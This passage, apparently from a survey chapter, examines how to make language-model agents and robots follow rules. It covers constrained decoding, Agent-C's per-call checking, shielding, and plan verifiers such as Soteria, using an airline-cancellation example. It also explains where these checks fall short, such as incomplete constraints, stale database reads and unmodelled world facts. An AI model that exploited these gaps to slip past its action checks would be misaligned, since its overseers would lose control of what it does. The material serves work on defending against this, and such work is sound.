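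These tests cover sentences and sequences of clothing images, not agents' plans. SELP, a 2024 system, had already constrained a language model's robot plans with linear temporal logic. *SEM-CTRL* (Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo, 2026) reports the most detailed recent results on planning and puts the domain's rules into the constraint. Its grammars include logical conditions and a record of the current situation, so a plan for stacking blocks may contain "pick up the red block" only when the robot's hand is empty and the block is free. For each candidate token, a logic solver tests whether some reading of the extended plan still meets all the conditions.

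Albinhassan and colleagues distinguish valid plans from correct ones. A plan that keeps picking up and putting down the same block is valid, because the robot can execute it, but it never reaches the goal. They use a tree search to look for plans that reach the goal, because writing the goal into the constraint, as F cancel does above, would require a new grammar for every problem. The search tries many continuations and scores each finished plan by its estimated distance from the goal. The mask leaves at most 15 tokens to consider at each step, so the search can go deep.

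They tested the parts separately on 50 block-stacking problems:

| Method | Llama 1B: executable plans | Llama 1B: goal reached | Llama 70B: executable plans | Llama 70B: goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0% | 0% | 40% | 30% |
| Mask for format only | 0% | 0% | 40% | 30% |
| Mask with domain rules | 100% | 6% | 100% | 40% |
| Domain rules, best of many samples | 100% | 56% | 100% | 90% |
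| Domain rules and tree search | 100% | 76% | 100% | 98% |

The mask with domain rules made every plan executable, but most still failed to reach the goal. Nearly all of the smaller model's success came from generating many plans and choosing among them. With this search, Llama 70B reached 96.8% on the full set of 600 problems, close to the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 (96.5%) and o4-mini (98.5%).

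The comparison with the reasoning models is uneven, because the search used distance estimates from a conventional planning program and the reasoning models did not. An airline has no comparable program to estimate how close a half-finished plan is to satisfying a customer. The results still support using a mask for rules and a separate method for quality.

### How masking changes the model's preferences

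Masking also changes which valid texts the model tends to write. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with strings of five binary digits. A string is valid if it is 00000 or starts with 1, which makes 17 valid strings. The model gives all 32 possible strings the same probability. If we sampled from this model and discarded the invalid strings, each valid string would turn up with probability 1/17.

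Masking gives a different result. Both digits can start a valid string, so the mask removes nothing at the first step and the model writes 0 half the time. If the first digit is 0, the mask forces four more zeros. The string 00000 therefore has probability 1/2, while each of the other 16 valid strings has probability 1/32.

The mask accounts for whether a token can lead to a valid text, but not for how likely the model is to produce one after that token. The exact correction multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model would finish with a valid text if it continued without the mask. This chance is 1/16 after a first digit of 0 and 1 after a first digit of 1. Renormalising gives 1/17 for a first 0 and 16/17 for a first 1, as required. For a real model, calculating this chance exactly would take too much computation, because it depends on every possible continuation.

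Plans can show the same distortion. Suppose that after a status check a model ends the plan half the time and cancels half the time, and that it adds the confirmation after only one in ten cancellations. Then 10 in 11 of its compliant plans contain no cancellation. With a mask for N3, the model still cancels half the time but must eventually confirm, so half the plans contain a cancellation. If the customer asked for a cancellation, this distorted distribution is better than the model's own distribution over compliant plans. Restoring the model's own preferences therefore improves plans only to the extent that those preferences are good.

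### Repairing the distortion

Grammar-aligned decoding approximates the exact correction by learning from repeated samples. Its standard method, ASAp (2024), records which prefixes led to dead ends and makes them less likely in later samples. Özgü and colleagues compared ASAp with plain masking on 14 small grammars for formulas about binary numbers, using Mistral-7B. They measured how far each method's distribution was from the distribution masking should have produced. With 100 samples per grammar, ASAp came closer than plain masking on only 3 of the 14, and it took 16.6 seconds per sample, compared with 3.0 for plain masking. More samples would have helped, but running the method to convergence would have taken too much computation. On a full grammar for SQL, the standard language for database queries, a single sample took about 84 minutes.

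Their own method, SHIM, learns the correction in advance. They let the model write 1,000 texts without constraints and label each one valid or invalid. A small statistical model then learns to predict validity from the next token and the position in the grammar, which the masking software already tracks. Training takes at most five minutes for each grammar. During generation, the software multiplies the probability of each allowed token by the predicted chance of validity. Of the two versions that use the grammar position, the simpler one came closer to the target than masking did on 12 of the 14 grammars and took 2.5 seconds per sample. On four SQL queries, it improved the match to the target for three and worsened it for one. These comparisons measure how closely the output follows the model's own probabilities, not the quality of the formulas or queries.

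Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, change the model itself. They have it generate several valid outputs for each input and use a frozen copy of the original model to score them. The model earns more reward when an output is likely given the input and when the input is easy to reconstruct from the output. The second criterion discourages vague answers. Training doesn't require examples of correct answers. On translation into sign-language notation, text classification and name extraction, the method scored 9.8 points higher on average than constrained decoding that takes the most probable allowed token at each step.

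A beam search on the untrained model can be an alternative that avoids the training run. For extracting names with an 8-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.857, compared with 0.787 for the trained model without a beam search. Training also ties the model to one grammar, and Tuccio and colleagues note that changing the grammar requires a new training run. An airline that revises its policy every month would do better with a correction that takes minutes to learn.

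### When the constraint excludes good plans

All of these repairs depend on the constraint allowing every output that the designer would accept. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) tested an existing TypeScript constraint that does not meet this condition. It blocks type errors but doesn't support some legitimate features, such as calling a function before defining it. Across six models, constrained programs passed their tests less often than unconstrained ones, except in two settings where the difference was not significant. For Qwen-2.5-32B on one benchmark, the pass rate was 72.3% with the constraint and 82.3% without it.

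In one case, a model was writing a call to isPalindrome, a function it would normally have defined a few lines later. The constraint blocked the rest of the name after "is", so the model wrote isNaN, an existing function that tests whether a value is not a number. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases, the model repeated the same text until it ran out of time.

Complete constraints produced better results. With a full grammar for TOML, a configuration file format, the share of outputs that exactly matched the reference rose from 31.3% to 48.1% for a 2-billion-parameter model and from 40.3% to 41.3% for Qwen-2.5-32B. It stayed at 62.5% for an 80-billion-parameter model because that model already made almost no syntax errors without the grammar. When Biagiola and colleagues changed the grammar to forbid the optional space before an equals sign, the 80-billion-parameter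 model's score fell from 62.5% to 1.9%, mostly because the model ran out of time. Forbidding comments had no such effect, so the damage depends on how strongly the model prefers what the constraint excludes.

Two models were also trained to stay within the incomplete TypeScript constraint. The training raised Qwen's pass rate under the constraint from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below the 82.0% it reached without the constraint.

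An agent's norms can be incomplete in the same way. Suppose the airline has two tools that show which flights a passenger has flown, but the automaton recognises only one of them as a status check. If the model plans to use the other tool, "cancel" stays masked. The model may then write a redundant check, or it may write "confirm" and end the plan, which complies with N2 and N3 but tells the customer about a cancellation that never happened. Before using a constraint, a designer can run the automaton over plans that people have judged acceptable and count how many it rejects. Biagiola and colleagues did something similar with 4,231 compilable programs that a model had written without constraints, and the constraint rejected 982.

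There is less evidence about agents' plans than about code. *Impact of decoding methods in LLMs on the correctness of agent action* compares constrained and unconstrained planning for ten open models in Minigrid, a set of small grid worlds where an agent must find keys and open doors. The constrained models used a grammar that made every plan follow a fixed JSON format, and the plans were also more accurate on average. Planning became 17 to 25 times faster for a 4-billion-parameter model because the grammar limited how much reasoning the model could write before its plan. The experiment did not test rules about the order of actions.

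### Speed and access

For a grammar, the cost of masking depends mainly on how the software finds the allowed tokens, since a current model may have between 128,000 and 262,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, timed five tools on a single processor thread. PSC is their own. These are the average times per token with the vocabulary of Llama 3, the smallest they tested:

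| Tool | JSON with a fixed schema | Java |
|---|---|---|
| XGrammar | 26 ms | 310 ms |
| Formatron | did not finish | 394 ms |
| GreatGramma | 8.6 ms | 21 ms |
| LLGuidance | 0.07 ms | 1.4 ms |
| PSC | 0.002 ms | 0.002 ms |

PSC is fast because it works out in advance which tokens are allowed in every situation the grammar can produce. With PSC, models generated text almost as fast as without any constraint. The preparation took about 30 seconds and 3 GiB of memory for a typical JSON schema with the Llama 3 vocabulary, about 8 minutes and 41 GiB for Java, and 78 minutes and 255 GiB for SQL. For JSON on a 1-billion-parameter model, the time PSC saved compared with LLGuidance made up for its preparation after about 25 seconds of use.

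The automaton for N2 and N3 is far smaller than any of these grammars, so software can store its masks in advance and look them up. Constraints that need a logic solver are slower. In the block-stacking tests, Albinhassan and colleagues' solver averaged 36 seconds per problem.

The methods also differ in the access they need. TRIDENT and SEM-CTRL have to read and change the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which is easy for anyone who runs an open model. SHIM needs the same probabilities but not the model's weights, while GrammarRL has to train the model.

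A commercial provider that withholds these probabilities may still accept a constraint and apply the mask itself. OpenAI introduced JSON schemas for its models' output in August 2024, and added regular expressions and context-free grammars for the input of custom tools in August 2025. A JSON schema works well for fixing the names of actions and the format of their arguments, but is awkward for rules about order in a list of any length. A regular expression can state any LTLf norm, because both describe exactly what some finite automaton accepts or a part of it. If k stands for check, x for cancel and m for confirm, the plans that satisfy N2 and N3 are those that match

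`m*(k(k|m)*(x(k|x)*m(k|m)*)*)?`

where the star means "any number of times", the bar means "or" and the question mark means "optional". This expression sets no maximum length. If the provider cuts the output off at a token limit, the plan may stop between a cancellation and its confirmation, so the developer has to build the limit into the expression or discard any plan that was cut off.

### Results that do not exist yet

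The automaton above moves to "Checked" as soon as the model writes "check", but N2 requires a clear result, which doesn't exist yet. The mask can guarantee that a check comes before the cancellation in the plan, but not that the check will clear the reservation. If the passenger has flown the outbound leg, a runtime that simply carries out the plan will cancel anyway and break N2.

Block-stacking avoids this problem because every action has a known outcome, unlike a query to an airline's database, whose result no automaton can predict. The constraint can compute in advance where each block will be after ten moves.

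A designer can reduce the problem by letting plans branch. The grammar might require every status check to be followed by two branches, one for a clear result and one for any other, and the mask would allow "cancel" only in the first. The plan then satisfies N2 whatever the result, as long as the runtime takes the right branch. But branching doesn't help the model choose a sensible action when the check returns something the designer didn't foresee when writing the grammar, such as a reservation that another agent has already changed.

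Missing values need a different solution. For N1, the grammar can leave out card numbers and offer a single refund destination, "original payment method", which the runtime replaces with the method on file. The model then cannot write a refund to another account. N4 is harder because the amount the agent may still pay depends on what the customer has already received that day. The mask can limit the plan's total to $200, but if the customer received $150 that morning, a plan that pays another $100 passes the mask and breaks the norm.

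If the agent writes one call at a time instead, the mask has access to these results but can no longer reserve room for the confirmation.

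## Constraining each action as the model generates it

If an agent writes one call at a time, a check on the text of each call can use the real results of all earlier calls. By the time the model writes "cancel", the result of the status check that N2 requires is already on record.

Checking each action during generation is similar to runtime enforcement, but a runtime monitor can act only on a finished call. A check during generation can erase the call's tokens and have the model continue from an earlier point, without the rejected call in its context.

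### Agent-C's language

Agent-C, which Kamath and colleagues published in December 2025, constrains each action as the model generates it. Its specifications use five predicates. In the table, P and Q are tools, and φ and ψ are conditions on the calls.

| Predicate | True of a trace if | Airline example |
|---|---|---|
| Forall(P, φ) | every call to P satisfies φ | no single payment exceeds $200 |
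| Exists(P, φ) | some call to P satisfies φ | the agent cancels A at some point |
| Before(P, φ, Q, ψ) | every call to P that satisfies φ has an earlier call to Q that satisfies ψ | N2 |
| After(P, φ, Q, ψ) | every call to P that satisfies φ has a later call to Q that satisfies ψ | N3 |
| Seq(P, φ, Q, ψ) | a call to P that satisfies φ occurs, and later a call to Q that satisfies ψ | the agent checks A and later cancels it |

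Designers can join these with "and", "or" and "not". Before only restricts the cancellation, so a session without one complies. Seq requires both calls to happen. In Agent-C's notation, N2 could read:

```
before(
  cancel(reservation=r), True,
  f:check_status(reservation=s),
  s == r && output(f) == "no flights flown"
)
```

"True" means the rule applies to every cancellation. The label f lets the last line refer to the result of the status check, and s == r requires that check to be for the same reservation the agent wants to cancel.

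Checking N1 requires database queries, which go through read-only functions that the tools' developers supply. Checking N4 also requires a query, to get the day's total, because none of the five predicates adds up amounts across calls.

A query could also make up for N2's lack of a time window by checking the airline's database to see whether the passenger has flown any leg by the time of the cancellation. But Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the data. If the passenger boards between the query and the cancellation, Agent-C will still allow the call.

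A condition may refer to the output of an earlier call but not of a later one. N3 can therefore require a call to the mail tool, but it cannot require the tool to report success. This restriction prevents a result from turning a permitted call into a violation after the call has run, and the proofs below rely on this.

Writing such specifications takes some expertise. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate a retail policy into specifications, giving it one worked example and a list of the available queries. The specifications repeated some checks unnecessarily, but an agent running on Qwen3-8B scored the same with them as with handwritten ones. This result is encouraging, though it covers only one policy and the prompt explained the language in detail.

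### Testing and rewriting a call

With an open model, Agent-C handles each call as follows:

1. The model writes the name of a tool.
2. The model writes the arguments one by one. If an argument has the wrong type, such as text where the tool expects a number, Agent-C erases only that argument and the model writes it again.
3. Once the call has all its arguments, Agent-C runs the queries for that tool.
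4. Agent-C adds the call and the query results to the trace, and the SMT solver looks for a continuation that satisfies the specification.
5. If the solver finds one, the call runs and its output joins the trace. Otherwise Agent-C erases everything back to the tool's name, and the model tries again, with a penalty on repeating the rejected call.

In step 4, Agent-C rejects a call only if every continuation violates the specification, so it allows temporary violations and blocks permanent ones. A stricter test that required every continuation to comply would reject almost every call, because an agent could always go on to cancel some other reservation without checking it.

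The solver has two minutes for each query. Agent-C accepts a call only if the solver finds a solution, so a timeout may block a compliant call but cannot allow a violation.

In the session with the mistaken status check, the agent looked up A, checked the status of B instead of A, and then tried to cancel A. The model writes "cancel" and "A", and both are well formed. This call would be the third in the trace, so N2 requires the first or second to be a status check on A. The first was a lookup and the second was a check on B, and nothing the model writes next can change them. The solver therefore finds no solution, and Agent-C erases the call.

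Suppose the model now writes a status check on A. Agent-C allows the check, the tool returns "no flights flown", and Agent-C then allows the next attempt to cancel A. If the tool had reported that the passenger had flown the outbound leg, Agent-C would reject every attempt to cancel A, and the model would have to explain this to the customer or hand over to a person.

Agent-C limits the number of attempts. When they run out, it inserts a call to a special tool, `emit_error`, whose only effect is to add an error message to the model's prompt. The method then works much like a monitor that reports why it blocked a call.

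With commercial models that don't expose their token probabilities, Agent-C has to resend the whole prompt for each attempt. This gives the same guarantee but uses more tokens. When Kamath and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B both ways, resending the prompt used about 1.7 times as many output tokens on retail tasks and 2.2 times as many on airline tasks.

### What the theorems cover

Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace can be continued in a way that satisfies the specification, it still can be after any accepted call. They also prove that every session ending in a state called End_safe complies with the specification.

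A session can also end in the state End_error. Suppose the agent has cancelled A, which the solver allowed because a confirmation could still follow. The model then writes a closing message to the customer instead of calling the mail tool. Agent-C adds an end marker to the trace and runs the solver again. No call can come after the marker, so the solver finds no way to satisfy N3. Agent-C closes the session in End_error and returns no text, leaving the cancellation in place and the customer without a confirmation.

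The second theorem does not cover this session, and no theorem guarantees that a session will reach End_safe. This is consistent with Ray's proof that no gate can be both sound and transparent for N3.

### Continuations that logic allows and the world does not

The solver has the norms and the trace, but no description of what the tools do. When it looks for a continuation, it may choose any future calls, with any arguments and results.

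This is enough to find dead ends caused by conflicts between the norms. Suppose the airline also forbids messaging a customer after the agent has recorded that they opted out. Once that record is in the trace, a cancellation would require a confirmation message that the other rule forbids. No continuation satisfies both rules, so Agent-C rejects the cancellation before it takes effect.

The solver doesn't detect dead ends caused by facts about the world. Suppose the specification also requires the agent to cancel A at the customer's request, and the status check shows the outbound leg as flown. No real continuation can satisfy both this requirement and N2, but the solver can still construct a hypothetical one in which the agent checks A again, the tool returns "no flights flown", and the agent cancels. Agent-C therefore treats the session as still able to comply, although a flown flight cannot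 become unflown. It also allows a cancellation for a customer who has no address on file, because the solver assumes that the agent can call the mail tool.

To exclude such continuations, a checker needs a model of how actions change the world. Engineers can often supply one for a robot that moves through a building.

### Predicting a robot's next step

Some robot models choose actions the way a language model chooses tokens. SPOC, PoliFormer and FLaRe, three models for household robots, receive camera images and an instruction such as "find a mug". At each step they assign a probability to every action on a short list, such as moving forward 0.2 metres or turning 30 degrees. Software can mask these actions just as it masks tokens. But the rules are usually about where the robot is, so the software also needs a dynamics model, a function that predicts the robot's next position from its current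 one and the action.

Rules for robots often use signal temporal logic (STL), which adds measured quantities and time limits to operators such as "always" and "eventually". For example, `F[0,60] charger` means that the robot reaches the charger within 60 time steps. STL also gives each path a robustness score, which is positive if the path satisfies the rule and negative if the path violates it. The further the score is from zero, the larger the margin.

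Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues (2025), in *SafeDec*, use such scores in two ways. For each possible action, their software predicts the next position and adds it to the path so far. Hard decoding gives the action a probability of zero if the extended path violates the rule. Soft decoding uses the robustness score r to adjust the action's logit, the raw score from which the model computes its probability:

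new logit = old logit + β · exp(α · r)

The designer sets α and β, which control how strongly the rule influences the choice. Kapoor and colleagues leave every action some chance of being selected, because hard masking can make the robot fail its task and because a slightly wrong dynamics model may predict that a safe action is unsafe. As a result, the robot may break the rule.

SafeDec handles rules that must hold at every moment, given the path so far, such as staying out of some regions, remaining inside others, or never re-entering a region the robot has left. One rule that Kapoor and colleagues test has the same form as N2. It requires the robot to avoid one region until it has visited another, or forever if it never does. They leave out rules that require the robot to reach something eventually.

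*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that handle objects, lists the limited evidence for safety measures applied during action generation as one of the field's persistent gaps.

### Shielding and the need to plan ahead

Even for a safety property, predicting one step ahead may not be enough. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading towards a cliff. The car has to brake long before the edge, while nothing has yet gone wrong.

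The paper gives the example of a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. With 95 litres in the tank, a one-step check would allow the valve to open, because the tank will hold at most 97 litres a second later. But the valve must then stay open for two more seconds, by which time the tank may need to hold 101 litres. Opening the valve can therefore lead to a dead end, where the controller must either break the three-second rule or let the tank overflow.

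Alshiekh and colleagues designed their method, shielding, for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Before learning starts, an algorithm treats the problem as a game between the controller and its environment, which may do anything that a simplified model of it allows. The algorithm computes the winning region, the set of states from which the controller can keep the rules forever, whatever the environment does. The shield then allows only actions that are certain to keep the system in this region. In the tank example, it prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

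The shield can either give the program a list of safe actions to choose from, which amounts to a mask, or check the program's choice and replace it if it is unsafe, as a runtime monitor would. The winning region is the same in both cases.

The guarantee holds only if the simplified model includes everything the environment can do. But if the model includes too much, the shield may forbid actions unnecessarily. For example, one version of N3 requires a confirmation within the next three calls. If the model allows the airline's mail server to fail every time, no state after a cancellation is in the winning region, so the shield forbids all cancellations. If the model instead assumes that the server always works, the shield allows cancellations, but the guarantee no longer holds when the server fails.

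### Reaching the charger in time

*Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (Yüksel and Aksaray, 2026) applies planning ahead to rules with deadlines. In its example, a robot has to find a TV remote and also reach a charger within 60 steps. No single step before the deadline violates this rule, so a one-step check cannot enforce it. The robot could move away from the charger at step 50, and the check would not detect a problem until step 60, when the robot is too far away.

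The method adds a second controller, whose only purpose is to satisfy the rule. For each possible action, the software simulates taking that action and then letting this controller drive for the rest of the 60 steps. It allows the action if the simulated path reaches the charger in time.

Suppose the robot is in a straight corridor, eight steps from the charger, with ten steps left. It may take one more step away, because it will then be nine steps from the charger with nine steps left. After that, the software allows only steps towards the charger. This is the same distance rule that kept plans with a maximum length out of dead ends, applied to positions in a building.

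Yüksel and Aksaray derive the new probabilities from an optimisation problem. Let p(a) be the model's probability for action a, and q(a) the probability after the change. They choose q to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(a) · log(q(a) / p(a))

An action drawn from q must be allowed with probability 1. The solution is to mask every other action and renormalise, as with tokens. This makes the smallest possible change at the current step, but over several steps it can still distort the relative probabilities the model assigns to whole sequences.

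The proof that the robot always satisfies the rule makes two main assumptions: that the robot moves exactly as the dynamics model predicts, and that the second controller can satisfy the rule from the starting position. Each allowed action leaves a path that the second controller can complete, so that controller's next action is also allowed, and the robot always has an allowed action. The method also requires a static environment and a map of the walls, the large furniture and the regions named in the rule, but not the location of the remote.

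If the robot slips and no allowed action remains, the second controller takes over, but without a guarantee. It also takes over if the model declares its task finished before the robot reaches the charger. The method can therefore make the robot take the required action, which an ordinary gate cannot do.

Yüksel and Aksaray tested the method in a simulated house. Each robot had to find a laptop while following a rule that required it to visit three regions within 180 steps and stay out of two others. They built one version of the second controller with funnel-based reward shaping and another with TGPO, and ran each combination 200 times. The robots satisfied the rule in every run with the method and in none without it, which is unsurprising because the unmodified models had no information about the rule. The table shows how often they found the laptop.

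| Model | Unmodified | Funnel-based controller | TGPO controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 81.5% | 71.5% | 59.0% |
| PoliFormer | 100% | 97.5% | 85.0% |
| FLaRe | 100% | 99.0% | 95.5% |

SPOC lost the most. It learned only by imitating demonstrations, and such models tend to do badly in situations the demonstrations did not include. The choice of second controller also matters, even though both options satisfied the rule every time. Yüksel and Aksaray suggest the TGPO controller may be more cautious. If it can satisfy the rule from fewer positions, the software forbids more actions, including some that a better controller could have recovered from.

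The perfect score for the rule follows from the proof when the dynamics model is accurate. The score doesn't show how the method would perform on a physical robot whose wheels slip, or in a house where someone has closed a door.

### Weighing uncertain futures

When outcomes are uncertain, a checker can estimate how likely each action is to end well. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, October 2026) defines a measure called feasible-future mass. In its simplest form, this is the probability that the robot will complete its task safely if it takes a given action and the same model then continues to control it. The general form also weights each future by its rewards and costs.

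Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to entering a narrow gap and 30% to taking a detour. It would finish safely 10% of the time after entering the gap and 70% of the time after taking the detour. Multiplying each action's probability by its chance of safe completion gives 0.07 and 0.21, which rescale to 25% for the gap and 75% for the detour. Token masking lacks the equivalent exact correction for text, which would weight each token by the chance that the finished text is valid.

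Nguyen and colleagues call an action a safe dead end if it looks safe in itself but the mass is zero. This label depends on the model, so a different controller might still be able to finish from there. Yüksel and Aksaray's test depends instead on what their second controller can do.

Computing the exact mass during a task would take too long, so Nguyen and colleagues built an approximation called VICS-G. It normally keeps the model's choice, but intervenes under a few conditions, such as when the model is about to repeat a move that has just failed or caused a collision. In those cases, it ranks a small set of likely actions by the model's own preference, the predicted safety of the next step, and a term based on recent events. This last term is a rule of thumb and doesn't certify that an action is safe. VICS-G also doesn't check moves that lead to a dead end without meeting any of its conditions.

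The tests of VICS-G covered three kinds of simulated household task, with two versions of the robot model for each. The simulator adds up a cost for unsafe events such as collisions. VICS-G lowered the average cost by between 1.9% and 57.5%, and task completion never fell by more than 2.5 percentage points. A decoder adapted from SafeDec's soft method lowered the cost by 36% to 88%, but completion fell by 3.5 to 20.3 points. In the hardest setting, the unmodified model completed 48.8% of tasks at an average cost of 15.1. The SafeDec-style decoder completed 30.8% at a cost of 3.0, and VICS-G completed 51.2% at a cost of 10.8.

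The SafeDec-style decoder's cost may be low partly because some episodes ended early, since its runs were shorter in all six settings. VICS-G kept the robot working, but most of the cost remained in five of the six. Nguyen and colleagues also compared versions of VICS-G with and without its term for future prospects. The term lowered the cost in four settings, but in one it raised the cost and reduced completion by 3 points.

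Another version simulated futures directly. At one decision per episode, it compared up to three actions by running four simulated continuations of each. The share of tasks completed with no safety cost rose from 27.9% to 30.2%, while overall completion stayed at 58.7%. The gain is small, and the comparison was exploratory. Simulating more continuations at more decisions would give better estimates but take more computing time, and the estimates would still depend on how accurately the simulator models movement and contact.

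## Verifying a finished plan before it runs

Since an airline agent cannot predict what a database will return, a plan verifier has to cover every result that a tool might return. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. The model writes a plan, and software puts it into a form that a program can check.
2. The verifier adds a description of what each tool needs and does.
3. The verifier checks every path through the plan against the specifications.
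4. If a path fails, the verifier reports the failure to the model, which writes a new plan.
5. The cycle repeats until a plan passes or the model runs out of retries.

Rejecting a plan before it runs wastes only the time and money spent on planning. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles security alerts. The agent needs approval to disconnect a computer from the network, which it usually does at the end of a long investigation. If the plan has no approval step, a plan check finds the fault before the investigation starts, while a check on each call finds it only after the investigation is over.

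The retries are necessary because models often fail to satisfy several rules at once. *LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra et al., 2025) reports that models from 2025, including GPT-5 and o3, did worse on planning puzzles as the number of constraints grew. In one puzzle, an agent has to reach a red ball. The shortest plan takes 4 actions without constraints and 14 with three constraints, one of which keeps a door locked. R1 ignored a constraint about moving a box, and o3 tried to pick the box up without facing it.

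### Plans that a program can read

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) checks the simplest kind of plan, a list of steps, for people planning everyday tasks. In one example, a family counsellor has to take three relatives to another room, one at a time, without leaving either of two quarrelling pairs alone together. GPT-4 writes the plan and extracts the rules from the user's request. It fits each rule into a temporal-logic template, then translates the rules and plan into the language of PRISM, a model checker. A model checker explores every state a system can reach and tests whether a formula holds. The user reads each rule in English and confirms or corrects it. If the plan breaks any rules, GPT-4 receives a list of them and tries again, up to three attempts in all.

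Users can also set how strict each rule is. A plan that breaks a hard rule fails, while one that breaks a soft rule passes with a warning. The tool samples rules by strictness, so it might skip a soft rule. A soft rule may suit a preference for morning meetings, but a norm such as N1 would have to be a hard rule.

Twelve people tried the tool with and without its parts. They rated the full version above GPT-4 alone for performance, usefulness and satisfaction, with no significant difference in ease of use. Removing the step in which users confirm the rules lowered ratings on the same three scales. Without that step, five participants gave up after at most two attempts because the tool had misunderstood their rules. The study did not measure how many plans followed the rules.

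Reading a rule back in English doesn't always expose a wrong formula, because the English can be the same whether the formula is right or wrong. The tool's template for "do not cook the meatballs until the ingredients are mixed" simplifies to G (¬cook U mix). This is right if "mix" stays true once the mixing is done. If "mix" is true only during the mixing step, the formula allows cooking only in that same step, so any plan with one action per step that includes cooking violates it.

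When a plan is written in prose, errors in translating it affect what the checker examines. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) measured this on plans from PlanBench, a benchmark that records which plans are valid. Language models turned each fact into a true-or-false variable, each action into a rule for changing the variables, and the goal into a formula of the form "eventually goal". The model checker NuSMV then gave a verdict, or "unknown" if it could not parse the translation. For comparison, the same language models judged the plans directly.

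| Method | Valid | Invalid | Unknown | Accuracy, leaving out unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, translation and NuSMV | 28.1% | 37.3% | 34.6% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4o, direct judgement | 40.4% | 59.6% | 0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5, translation and NuSMV | 50.6% | 42.5% | 6.9% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5, direct judgement | 57.6% | 42.4% | 0% | 99.6% |

GPT-5 was more accurate when it judged the plans directly than when it translated them for NuSMV to check, and it took about a third of the time. Some of its translations passed NuSMV's check although they did not fully match the original plan. NuSMV's verdict is exact for the model it receives, but it may not hold for the plan if the translation is inaccurate.

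*VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) uses a temporal formula for each household task but no model checker. A language model reads the plan a few actions at a time, with statements from the formula as hints, and decides which steps to move, remove or add. Removing the formula raised the average number of ordering errors only from 9.47 to 9.80 per plan, while removing the model's review raised it to 16.48. Such a review can improve a plan but doesn't prove that the plan has any particular property.

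It is safer to have the model write the plan in a formal language from the start, so that ordinary software can convert it the same way every time. *As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026) does this for farm robots, and Nikolaou and colleagues do it for agents whose plans are short Python programs. Soteria (He and colleagues) uses its own plan language.

| Work | Plan | Converted for the checker by | Branches | Checker |
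|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | List of steps | Language model | No | PRISM |
| Ramani and colleagues | Prose | Language model | No | NuSMV |
| Zuzuárregui and Carpin | XML, a structured text format | Fixed program | Yes | SPIN |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | Restricted Python | Fixed program | Yes, but without their conditions | nuXmv |
| He and colleagues | Soteria's plan language | Fixed program | Yes, with conditions | Dafny |

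### A cancellation plan, state by state

A Soteria plan is a graph in which each state is a stage of the procedure and each transition to another state makes at most one tool call. A transition may have a guard, a condition on the data collected so far that decides whether the agent may take the transition. End states are either accepting (the task is complete) or halting (the agent cannot safely continue).

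The running example in He et al. is a request to cancel reservation RES123. The airline allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking and only if the passenger has not taken any of the flights. The planner first proposes the plan below. The last column assumes simple tool contracts, for instance that the lookup returns the record for the reservation number it receives.

| State | What the plan does | Facts known on arrival |
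|---|---|---|
| LOOKUP | Looks up the reservation | The reservation number is valid |
| CHECK_AGE | Computes the hours since booking | Also: the record belongs to that number |
| CHECK_RULES | Goes to DO_CANCEL if hours ≤ 24, otherwise to NOT_PERMITTED | Also: "hours" is the time since booking |
| DO_CANCEL | Cancels the reservation | Also: hours ≤ 24 |
| DONE (accepting) | Ends | Also: the reservation is cancelled |
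| NOT_PERMITTED (halting) | Ends without cancelling | As at CHECK_RULES, and hours > 24 |

The verifier works out the last column by itself. Let Σ(s) be the facts known at state s. A transition with guard g, calling a tool whose contract promises Q, passes on

Σ(s) ∧ g ∧ Q

to the next state. If several transitions lead to the same state, the verifier joins their facts with "or". In a fuller version of the plan, business-class passengers may also cancel, as may insured passengers with a health or weather reason. The verifier then knows at DO_CANCEL only that at least one of the three grounds applies.

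### The three checks

Soteria turns each requirement into a verification condition, a formula that must be true if the plan is correct. Dafny, an automated program verifier, tries to prove these formulas for all possible values of the plan's variables, with a limit of ten seconds per state.

Soteria first checks that, at every tool call, the known facts and the guard imply what the tool's contract requires. If the cancellation tool requires a valid reservation number, the facts at DO_CANCEL imply that the number is valid. They would also imply that the 24-hour limit is met if the airline wrote that limit into the contract, because the plan reaches DO_CANCEL only when it is met.

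The progress check looks for unreachable states and for states where the plan could get stuck. A state is unreachable if its facts contradict each other. The plan can get stuck if some values satisfy none of the guards. Here the guards "hours ≤ 24" and "hours > 24" cover every case. Had the planner written "hours < 24" and "hours > 24", a booking made exactly 24 hours ago would satisfy neither guard, and the plan would get stuck.

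The policy check needs a history of the calls. Soteria adds bookkeeping that exists only during verification: a step counter, a log of calls for each tool that a specification mentions, and a record of which tools' results contributed to each variable. At every end state the logs must satisfy every specification. For N2 this means that each entry c in the cancellation log has a matching entry f in the log of flown-status checks:

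f.step < c.step, f.reservation = c.reservation and f.result = true

where "true" means that the passenger has flown no flights.

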